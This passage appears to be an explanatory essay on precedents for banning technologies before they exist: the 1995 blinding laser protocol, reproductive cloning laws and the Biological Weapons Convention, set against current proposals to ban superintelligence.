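# Precedents for Banning a Technology Before It Is Built

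## What counts as banning a technology before it is built?

A preemptive ban is a legal prohibition that governments adopt before a technology is in general production or use. Such bans are rare, and most concern weapons or human reproduction. Four cases come up often. A 1995 treaty forbids armies to use lasers designed to blind people. Many countries outlaw reproductive cloning, which creates a child who is a genetic copy of an existing or earlier person. Many also outlaw heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons.

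Campaigners now want to add superintelligence to the list. The word means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, though legal drafts define it in different ways. Nobody has shown that such a system exists, but Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that it "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The legal paper *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) puts their number at about 68,000.

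Critics answer that it makes no sense to ban something that does not exist. Gizmodo reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that regulating AI at that point would be like regulating jet airlines before they were invented. AI has changed a great deal since then, but critics still make this argument. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, dismissed the proposed bans as speculation and recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. A writer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, argued more neutrally in 2023 that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will come, so policymakers have to work from assumptions, as they do about whether China will invade Taiwan.

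The favourite precedent among advocates of banning a technology before it is built is the ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to diplomats, offered it as a model for prohibiting fully autonomous weapons, which by the memorandum's own account did not exist yet. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have since applied the same precedent to AI in general. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a full treaty and cites the laser protocol as proof that states have acted against a dangerous technology in advance.

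A legislature can forbid an act that nobody has yet performed, and several have. Creating a cloned child is a crime in many countries, though nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. The objection to banning a technology before it is built is stronger when it concerns knowledge, because the further off a technology is, the less its opponents know about what exactly to forbid, and the weaker their evidence of harm.

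Some of the advocates' examples don't qualify either. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain has regulated powerful technologies "before they fully materialised". His example is in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s, but the first IVF baby was born in 1978. He also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states concluded nearly eighty years after armies used poison gas in the First World War. Both may be good examples of regulation, but both came after the technology existed. Even the laser ban counts as preemptive only by the looser standard that campaigners used in Global Issues' *Rights Groups Call for Ban on Futuristic Killer Robots* (2012), which is that the ban came before armed forces had widely produced or fielded the weapon, rather than before it existed.

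A sceptic can accept every item on the pruned list and still deny that any of them is a useful precedent for banning general AI, because the people who might have broken those earlier bans lacked a strong reason to. States agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but this gave up little military advantage, since submarines could already approach a target and launch without warning. Soldiers have no great need for blinding lasers because they can shoot their enemies. General AI, however, would be useful for almost everything, and companies already earn a great deal from its forerunners. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015) makes a related argument about autonomous weapons, criticising Human Rights Watch for overlooking crucial differences between them and lasers. General AI differs from lasers even more than autonomous weapons do,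 because it is not specifically a weapon.

Careful advocates concede much of this. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on the draft treaty, Scher (2025) told his audience to take the precedents as evidence that a treaty is not a crazy idea, but warned them against concluding that it would be easy. He and his co-authors write that precedent shows a plan can be carried out, not that it will work. Scher also argues that states should have less reason to cheat than they do with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) would kill its owner along with everyone else. That holds only if their leaders believe it, since a government that expects to control the system has every reason to want it first.

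### The stages a ban can reach

A ban can apply at any of several stages in a technology's life, and people who cite precedents often don't say which. For a germ weapon, research means studying how a bacterium survives in the air. Development turns that knowledge into a design, and testing tries the design on animals or over open ground. Production means growing the agent in quantity, stockpiling means keeping filled munitions in a bunker, transfer means giving or selling them to someone else, and use means releasing them on an enemy.

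The late stages are the easiest to forbid, because everybody can recognise an attack and a ban on use does not restrict laboratories or factories. But such a ban leaves the capability in place. The laser protocol covers use and transfer, so a state that has joined it may still design, build and store blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch (2016) called for a much broader ban, covering the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and the draft treaty on superintelligence goes further still.

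The draft ban on superintelligence covers more than use because its authors expect a superintelligence to be dangerous from the moment it works, whereas a blinding laser harms nobody while it sits in a warehouse. They compare creating a single superintelligence with a mass thermonuclear exchange, so they think a ban on use would come too late. They also think nobody can tell in advance which step would produce one. Scher likens AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The draft therefore forbids development, some kinds of research and any training run above a fixed amount of computation. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and they estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that number for its R1 model. The limit would therefore have prohibited a model that people were already using.

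Critics have also raised the opposite objection, that a ban can cover technology that already exists. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors say in their press release that today's models automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw products now on the market. He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. The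 press release does not settle how a court would read the bill, but his reading of the text is a natural one. The sponsors may not mind this result, since the bill would also pause advanced AI development.

The critics call a ban premature because its target does not exist, and sweeping because it catches technology that does. These complaints are compatible, because stopping a technology before it exists means forbidding an earlier step, which usually has other uses. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, insists that a ban can be narrow. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he writes that his target is autonomous AI that no human can control, and that his draft bill would leave other AI development alone. He is right only if some stage of development is late enough to spare ordinary AI and early enough to prevent superintelligence.

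### Four legal forms

On paper, the strongest form of ban is a treaty, but it binds only its parties, the states that have formally accepted it. Some treaties have protocols, which are further treaties that states join separately. The laser ban, for example, is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty on inhumane weapons. States can weaken a treaty by staying out or leaving. Scher and colleagues note that observers generally credit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear powers down, but that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb without signing it, and North Korea signed and then withdrew.

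A national law binds people and companies directly and can send them to prison, but it applies only within that country. A commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, still recommends that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home first and then recruit other states. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill along those lines on 8 September 2026. One country acting alone may not achieve much. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States halted without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

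Funding bans appear weaker still, because the government withholds its own money but leaves the activity legal. When President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning in 1997, private laboratories remained free to try it. But some funding bans have almost the same effect as a prohibition. Since December 2015, US spending laws have forbidden the Food and Drug Administration, the country's medicines regulator, to spend money on reviewing trials of heritable gene editing, and nobody may lawfully run such a trial without that review.

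A voluntary moratorium has no legal force. Scientists or companies agree to stop, usually until a review or until they meet some condition, and any of them can start again. Often they never reach an agreement because each waits for the others. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

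In the AI debate people use these words loosely. The 2025 statement calls for a "prohibition" but also says when governments may lift it, so the measure would be a moratorium with the force of law. Hunt supports the same demand and calls it a moratorium. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades, and the Sanders–Casar bill combines an outright ban on superintelligence with a pause on the advanced AI that might lead to it.

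### What existed when each ban came

The four standard cases differ on every one of these points.

| Case | What existed at the time | Stages forbidden | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser weapons (CCW protocol, 1995) | Working prototypes, but no wide deployment | Use and transfer | Yes, for parties |
| Reproductive cloning (national laws; European protocol, 1998) | A cloned sheep, born in 1996; no cloned child | Creating a cloned child; in some countries, also making cloned embryos for research | Yes, where a state has a law or has joined the protocol; a United Nations declaration of 2005 does not bind |
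| Heritable gene editing (European convention, 1997; scientists' calls for restraint from 2015) | In 1997, no practical method; in 2015, edited embryos in the laboratory and no births | Altering the DNA that descendants inherit; in some countries, also research on embryos | Mixed: the convention and national laws bind, the scientists' calls do not |
| Biological weapons (BWC, 1972) | Weapons that several states had built, tested and stockpiled | Development, production, stockpiling and transfer; an earlier treaty of 1925 covers use | Yes, for parties, but without inspections |

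Biological weapons fit the category of technologies banned before they were built least well. Japan had used them in China decades before the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and the United States and the Soviet Union had both run large programmes. The BWC is a disarmament treaty, so it is a mistake to cite it as a ban on something not yet built. It does show states agreeing to forbid development as well as use, which the superintelligence proposals require and the laser protocol does not do. Cloning and gene editing come closest to the strict sense of "before it is built", since laws against them were passed before any cloned or gene-edited child was born. However, most of the force behind these two bans comes from national law and professional restraint, and no worldwide treaty binds states on either.

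The table does not show whether parties complied. Compliance depends largely on verification, which means checking that others are keeping their commitments, for example through inspections or monitoring. During the Cold War, neither Washington nor Moscow would take the other's word that it had scrapped its missiles, and their later agreements let each side check. What inspectors can check depends on the technology's stage of development. Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo but not a scientist's idea, which is why Scher calls the ban on AI research one of the weak points of his plan.

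Verification is harder when a technology serves both permitted and forbidden purposes (dual use). The fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so an inspector learns little from finding one. Scher thinks AI is a harder case than nuclear technology, where people can at least tell a power station from a bomb. He argues that making AI more powerful directly makes it more dangerous.

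Some bans survive poor verification because of stigma, a shared judgement that a technology is abhorrent, which deters people even without enforcement. An officer willing to order more artillery may refuse to use plague as a weapon. Scher grants that AI does not yet carry this stigma. It usually develops after people see what a weapon does, as Europeans did with poison gas, but campaigners against blinding lasers had to build it while the victims were still mostly hypothetical.

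## Why did states ban blinding laser weapons in 1995?

By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by 1995, when it agreed to give up blinding ones. American opposition had been the main obstacle to a treaty, so explaining the ban largely means explaining why the United States changed its position. Much of the evidence comes from people who wanted the ban. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, wrote *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Peters, who represented Human Rights Watch at the negotiations, wrote *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Both are frank about the treaty's weaknesses, but they naturally give campaigners a large role.

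### From the first proposals to January 1995

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs. A laser can also, in a fraction of a second, destroy part of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because the eye's lens focuses the beam there. Binoculars make the injury worse by collecting more light. In the mid-1970s American companies started developing lasers as weapons, first for helicopters and later for soldiers to carry.

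Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and Doswald-Beck recalls that most of the others had not heard of them and thought they were science fiction. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations that autumn and again in 1987, but met the same indifference.

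The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991 to gather evidence. Laser specialists and eye doctors worked out what the beams would do to people. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, because governments that opposed a new rule argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. About half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, according to an estimate Peters cites, but blinded soldiers never do. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether the law already forbade blinding soldiers with lasers, but most wanted a new protocol to the CCW.

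France created an opening for a ban in 1993 when it asked for a conference to review the CCW. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, and Sweden had to lobby hard before other governments would leave room for anything else. Thirteen countries spoke about a laser ban at a preparatory meeting in August 1994, and twelve supported it. By January 1995, 25 countries did. Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. The conference was likely to work by consensus, so the United States could have stopped the ban on its own.

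### Which weapons existed

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch (1995) named ten American laser weapon programmes. The military said they were meant to disrupt optical equipment, from binoculars to infrared sensors, but the organisation concluded that all ten could probably blind people too. Its second report that year, *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), listed five that had reached the prototype stage: Stingray, Outrider, Dazer, Cobra and the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). The Army had sent two of these to the Gulf War, Stingray mounted on armoured vehicles and the hand-held Dazer, but troops did not use either.

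The LCMS was the closest to mass production. It fitted on an M-16 rifle and, according to the Army, could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. On 31 August 1995 the Army gave the manufacturer, Lockheed Sanders, a $16.8 million contract for fifty working units and twenty-five low-power training units, as the start of a plan to buy about 2,500. Arkin reports a smaller order of twenty units for $12 million. Either way, the Army had placed a first order but had not yet equipped its troops.

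China had a similar device. At an arms fair in the Philippines that spring, the state arms company Norinco exhibited the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted "laser disturber". American officials always described their lasers as weapons against equipment, but Norinco's sales leaflet listed the ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy soldier's eyes among the ZM-87's main uses. The publisher Jane's reported that Russia, France, Britain, Germany and Israel were also developing laser weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

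The Royal Navy carried the Laser Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. Doswald-Beck describes it as the only blinding laser that anyone had deployed. The British government gave Parliament a milder account in January 1995, saying that it had investigated temporary dazzle in 1983, tested one system and stopped, and that it had no plans for a laser designed to blind permanently.

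### Why Washington changed its mind

American officials had condemned blinding lasers when they thought the Soviet Union might use them. Soviet ships had pointed lasers at Western aircraft, and in 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that Moscow could deploy such weapons against people. In 1989 the two governments agreed not to use lasers in peacetime in ways that might injure each other's forces. Four more incidents occurred that autumn before the agreement took effect, and one injured an American's eyes. Yet in 1988 US Army lawyers had concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful, reasoning that it was more humane than comparable injuries and that many ordinary wounds also outlast a war.

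Three members of Congress, Patrick Leahy, Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums, wrote to the administration around the turn of 1995 to support a ban. President Clinton answered in February that negotiating on lasers might divert attention from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing, since the same three politicians were leading the campaign against landmines. Human Rights Watch published its list of programmes in May, and Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC with prompting a high-level review in the Pentagon. She also thinks the news about the ZM-87 and the LCMS helped the campaign, because many ministries had assumed such weapons were a long way off. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry.

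Perry announced the new policy on 1 September, the day after the Army signed the LCMS contract and about three weeks before the treaty conference opened in Vienna. The Pentagon would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support an international ban on them. Human Rights Watch suspected that officials chose this wording to protect the LCMS. Army lawyers had written in 1994 that a ban on lasers designed solely to blind would not affect the LCMS, since its main purpose was to disrupt optical devices. But on 5 October, as delegates in Vienna were finishing the text, the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS.

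There are several compatible explanations for the cancellation. Perry's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said that Perry wanted the United States to take the lead by renouncing the weapon and hoped to stop its spread. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that Bacon also said the LCMS had little real value and needed a backpack so heavy that the soldier could carry nothing else. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* quotes John Gresham, who blamed the public stigma of laser weapons. The weight alone does not explain the timing, because the backpack was just as heavy in August, when the Army was still willing to buy the weapon.

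### The four articles

The Vienna conference spent four half-day sessions on lasers. A handful of the most interested states settled the hardest wording privately on 3 October and presented it to the others as the only version they could accept. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, but its main business, the landmine talks, ended in deadlock.

Article 1 forbids parties to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and its language closely follows Perry's announcement. Delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". The French took it to mean that blinding had to be the weapon's only purpose, and the British would have preferred "primarily". The Americans explained that a weapon would count even if blinding was only one of its functions, and the ICRC persuaded the conference to write this into the text. The ban therefore covers a weapon designed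 both to burn out sensors and to blind people. It does not cover a rangefinder that is powerful enough to blind but was not designed to do so.

The article also limits the ban to "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. A soldier looking through binoculars or a gunsight has enhanced vision, so on a literal reading a party could use a weapon designed only to blind people who are looking through binoculars. Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer the banned weapons to anyone. Austria pushed for this because a party might otherwise pass them to a state outside the treaty, which would be free to use them.

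Article 2 requires parties to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people with other lasers, including by training their troops. An earlier draft had prohibited aiming lasers at people's eyes as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face a war crimes charge. Germany replied that soldiers were more likely to be victims of blinding lasers than defendants. The objectors largely won, and the final text places the duty on governments rather than individual soldiers.

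Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers. The laws of war similarly forbid an army to aim at civilians but let it attack a military target knowing that some could be hurt. On the evening of 3 October the negotiators added that the exemption includes lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this cannot excuse blinding someone who is using binoculars. A laser that hits a camera does not harm the operator, who is looking at a screen, so any blindness among people nearby is accidental. Binoculars pass the beam straight into the eye and are not damaged, so the laser does nothing except blind the user. This reading is sensible, but the article does not make the distinction, and a month later the European Parliament complained that the protocol left loopholes for lasers that target optical systems.

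Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a loss of sight that is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. It sets the threshold at 20/200 vision, at which a person sees at 20 feet only what someone with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale measures blurring, like that caused by cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number so that they could tell whether anyone had violated the protocol, and one said its weapons designers needed it too.

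### What the protocol leaves out

Ten states wanted the protocol to ban the production of blinding lasers as well as their use and transfer. Four others refused, arguing that a production ban would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The committee's chairman agreed that such a ban would need intrusive checks. Austria proposed that parties at least consult one another about compliance problems, and India backed the idea, but the conference ran out of time. As a result, nobody inspects laser factories, and the protocol provides no procedure for investigating a suspected breach.

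The delegates agreed that the protocol should cover civil wars as well as wars between states, but it has no clause on which wars it applies to. They had meant to copy the wording from the new landmine rules, which the conference failed to finish. In their final declaration, they recognised the need for a "total prohibition" of blinding lasers and left the issues of production and compliance to a future conference.

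These gaps led to a dispute almost immediately. On 1 November 1995 a US Army lawyer argued in a preliminary analysis that the protocol prohibited only the mass blinding of soldiers, so an army could still blind them one at a time. Leahy and Evans protested, and in May 1996 Perry rejected the interpretation. He accepted that the protocol permitted research, development and production, but wrote that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use. This was a policy that a later defence secretary could change without breaching the protocol.

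### Testing the explanations

Human Rights Watch, in its 2015 memorandum, argues that moral revulsion played a large role in the ban. It relies on the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision of the laws of war. Under the clause, soldiers and civilians in cases no treaty covers are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers think a weapon can be illegal just because it fails these standards, while others use them only to interpret existing rules. Doswald-Beck appealed to the clause at the 1991 meeting, and speakers at Vienna called blinding lasers inhumane and abhorrent. The ICRC had encouraged this reaction with a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

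The European Parliament called for a ban in June 1995, before the conference, but its appeal to the Martens Clause came too late to help bring the ban about. The organisation's memorandum cites that appeal as evidence and dates it to June. Doswald-Beck and Peters both quote the same words from a resolution of 16 November, which welcomed the protocol after its adoption.

Revulsion had some effect. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that whether or not blinding was legal, many people were uncomfortable with it. But the ICRC had sent all states its full findings on the horrors of blindness by early 1994, and Washington still opposed a protocol a year later. Critics also find the moral reasoning odd. Drollette (2014) recalls that defenders of the research thought blinding people no worse than burning them with napalm. *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, a lawyer's commentary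 in Just Security, points out that an army may lawfully kill a soldier with a laser but may not use one designed to blind him, and accuses the ICRC of implying that death is preferable to disability. Human Rights Watch had replied to a version of this argument in 1995, saying that soldiers would use the laser to make killing easier, so lethal fire would probably follow the blinding. That reply is good for a tank battle but weaker when a guard would otherwise have to shoot.

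Lodal's second reason, given in the same sentence, was that the Pentagon could find "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. The technical evidence supports him. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken the beam, and the soldier firing it often can't tell whether he has hit anyone. Human Rights Watch concluded, based on information from people who worked on the American programmes, that the weapons would add little in a major battle, where the Army already had accurate long-range missiles and guns. But Army studies in the early 1980s had called lasers highly effective, and in 1995 the Marine Corps still had a formal requirement for one. The weapon's limited value made it easy to give up, but Washington could have done so years earlier and acted only after the campaign had made it a political problem.

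Crootof adds that armies had substitutes, in particular dazzlers, lasers meant to blind people only temporarily, which American troops used in Iraq. Dazzlers help explain why the ban has lasted, but they are a weaker explanation of why states adopted it, because in 1995 several experts doubted that anyone could build a laser that would only dazzle. A beam that dazzles at one distance will cause permanent damage closer up. American commanders weren't sure about dazzlers either. When Marines took experimental lasers to Somalia that January, their general, Anthony Zinni, forbade them to dazzle people, and they shone the lasers on people's chests as a warning instead.

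Advocates also argued that the United States would soon lose its lead in blinding lasers. The weapons would be light and easy to move, and the ICRC predicted that in mass production they would cost no more than a rifle. Experts at its 1991 meeting expected rich countries to keep the technology to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. After that, their own troops would face it, and might be especially vulnerable because they relied heavily on binoculars and other optical devices. A Marine Corps planning document warned that enemy lasers already put Marines with such devices at risk of permanent blindness. On this view, a leading army would be better off with a ban than if the weapon spread.

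Human Rights Watch claims that this reasoning helped to convince militaries. Bacon's remarks about stopping the spread of a dangerous weapon suggest that it influenced the Pentagon, and a rival had just offered such a weapon, the ZM-87, for sale. But the argument had weaknesses. The planned price of the LCMS was between $85,000 and $100,000, so a cheap blinding rifle was only a forecast. The leader also benefits from a ban only if it restrains the others, which is hard to guarantee without inspections. And twenty or thirty years is a long time in military planning, although the ICRC thought it short beside the social costs. The argument probably persuaded militaries because the lead was worth so little. If the LCMS had been a decisive weapon, a twenty-year monopoly would have been very attractive.

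The drafting history gives the clearest evidence that states agreed because the text protected their other lasers. Britain warned that the original wording would force it to restrict its rangefinders, which would make other weapons less accurate. Japan and the European Union supported a ban provided it did not restrict legitimate military lasers, and the United States wanted to keep lasers for targeting and for countering optical devices. The negotiators rewrote the draft until it met these demands. This explains how the conference reached consensus and why the treaty is so narrow, but not why states wanted a ban.

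### The record since

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, after twenty states had ratified it. Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding laser programmes, and that Clinton had promised to respect the protocol although the Senate had not yet approved it. The organisation also warned that the Pentagon appeared to be modifying some of the old weapons, including the Saber 203 and a version of the LCMS, for use as dazzlers. According to Doswald-Beck, Norinco seemed to have taken its anti-personnel laser off the market by 1996.

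No army is known to have mass-produced lasers designed to blind, or to have used one in battle. Human Rights Watch overstated this in a 2015 memorandum, which claimed that blinding lasers "have never been produced or used in armed conflict" and suggested that the stigma created by the ban may be partly responsible. The organization's 1995 report described working prototypes and a production contract, and concluded only that no country was believed to have begun full-scale production or fielded the weapons in significant numbers. It also quoted American military intelligence as finding it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, where the two sides may have turned rangefinders and other equipment on each other's troops.

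Crootof wrote in 2015 that no state had violated the protocol. No breach had come to light, but nobody is responsible under the protocol for looking for one, and many troubling uses of lasers are lawful. A dazzler is legal if its designers meant the effect to be temporary, even though it may blind someone who is too close. In 2018 the Pentagon accused Chinese forces in Djibouti of pointing lasers at American aircraft and slightly injuring two airmen's eyes. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew. China rejected both accusations. Even if they were true, neither incident would clearly be a breach, because the injuries were not permanent and the countries were not at war.

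By the end of 2014 the US Navy had fitted the USS Ponce with a more powerful kind of laser, which burns aircraft and small boats. The protocol permits this weapon because blinding is not one of its functions. China has also developed a laser weapon, the LY-1. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) examines what the protocol means for China, which is a party, and for Indonesia, which is not.

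By March 2025 the protocol had 111 parties, out of 128 for the CCW, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN disarmament office, UNODA. In 1995 the Pentagon suspected Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria of wanting to turn commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. Only Iraq has joined the CCW, although Iran spoke in favour of a laser ban in 1994 and told the Vienna conference that it considered all deliberate blinding with lasers in battle illegal. The protocol does not bind the other four states, so if they have held back, its legal force cannot be the reason. Stigma may have deterred them, or they may have decided, as the Pentagon did, that they had little use for the weapon.

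## Did bans stop human reproductive cloning?

Many governments have outlawed cloning children, and no cloned child has been confirmed in the thirty years since the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. This makes cloning look like the best case for banning a technology early, but there might have been no cloned children even without the laws, because the method is very unreliable and few people have asked for it.

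### How nuclear transfer works

Identical twins are natural clones, formed when an embryo splits early on and each half grows into a baby. Copying somebody who already exists takes a different method, nuclear transfer, which *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* describes. A technician removes the chromosomes from an unfertilised egg and fuses the egg with a body cell from the person being copied. An egg normally carries half the usual number of chromosomes and gets the rest from a sperm, but here the body cell supplies all of them. An electric pulse or a chemical then makes the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. After about a week it becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells that can implant in a surrogate mother's womb.

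The hard part of cloning is resetting the donor's DNA. A skin cell contains the genes for a whole body, but chemical marks keep many of them switched off, and the egg often fails to clear those marks properly. The embryo's cells may then keep behaving like skin cells, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, part of a report by opponents of cloning.

Scientists had already cloned mammals from embryo cells, beginning with a sheep in 1984. Dolly mattered because her donor cell came from an adult, a six-year-old ewe, whose udder supplied it. According to Roslin Institute's *The Life of Dolly*, nobody at the time thought an adult cell would work. Harry Griffin, the institute's assistant director, reported that the team made 277 reconstructed eggs and that 29 of them grew into blastocysts. The team put these into 13 surrogates, and only one gave birth,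 according to AnimalResearch.info's *Cloning Dolly the sheep*.

Cloning monkeys took another two decades. A team in Shanghai announced the first two in 2018, and accounts of its success rate differ because it used two kinds of donor cell. CGTN's *Chinese scientists clone monkeys in world first* cites the head of the team's institute as saying that 79 embryos in 21 surrogates led to the two survivors. GeekWire gives a total of 260 embryos and reports that both survivors came from fetal cells, while two clones made from adult cells died within hours. Copying a living person would require starting from adult cells, which are harder to clone.

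The team managed that a year later, when Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, reported five clones of a 16-month-old monkey. But the same method failed in a second species, the rhesus monkey. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, describe a single live birth from 484 embryos, and that infant died within a day. The clones' placentas were often thick and calcified, and lacked some of the normal chemical marks. The researchers therefore took an embryo made by ordinary fertilisation and replaced its inner cells, which form the body, with those of a cloned embryo, so that the fertilised embryo supplied most of the placenta. One healthy male was born and was still alive after two years.

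| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Alive at last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 | Lived six years |
| Monkeys from fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Monkeys from a young adult's cells, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 5 | 5, aged 7 to 20 weeks |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkeys, replaced placenta cells, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

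The apparent improvement in the last row, to one birth in eleven, is based on a single birth, so the underlying rate could be below 1 per cent or as high as 40. The 11 embryos were also what remained from 113 cloned eggs. In most mammals the standard method still gives live births only 1 to 3 per cent of the time.

### National laws and their gaps

President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning in 1997, within two weeks of the announcement of Dolly. He also asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily and called on Congress to pass a law. Congress never has, although hardly anyone there defended cloning babies. The New Atlantis' *Part Four* attributes this to a dispute about research. Scientists hoped to take stem cells from cloned embryos and grow tissue that a patient's body would not reject. Most Republicans wanted to ban this research along with the cloning of children,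 while most Democrats wanted to protect it.

Senator Dianne Feinstein's 1998 bill would have imposed a million-dollar fine for implanting a cloned embryo but allowed scientists to make one. Opponents called such bills "clone-and-kill" laws, because a scientist who may not implant an embryo can only freeze or destroy it. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning, including the making of embryos, by 265 votes to 162 in 2001 and passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a bill that banned only the cloning of children, by 213 votes to 204.

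In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to hospital and university review boards that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, and that it would refuse on safety grounds. It took no further action. By the mid-2010s seven states had banned all human cloning and ten had banned only cloning to produce a child, while more than half of the states had no cloning law.

European governments moved faster. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, an organisation of states separate from the European Union, opened for signature a protocol that prohibits any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol allows no exceptions. It took effect in 2001, but neither Britain nor Germany has joined.

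Both countries had laws of their own, but the British one seemed to have a gap. In 1990 Parliament had outlawed replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, the method people then expected cloning to use. Dolly's makers instead replaced the nucleus of an egg. The act also defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which nuclear transfer does not involve. In November 2001 an anti-abortion group, the ProLife Alliance, persuaded the High Court that the act therefore did not cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for placing in a woman an embryo made other than by fertilisation. Higher courts later ruled that the 1990 act had covered cloned embryos after all, and in 2008 Parliament made the ban part of a wider law.

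Germany had avoided this trouble by forbidding a result rather than a method. Its 1990 statute makes it a crime to create, by any method, an embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo or person. Canada's 2004 law likewise forbids making a human clone "by using any technique". American bills have usually named the technique, which makes them more precise but less likely to cover a new one.

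### Why the United Nations settled for a declaration

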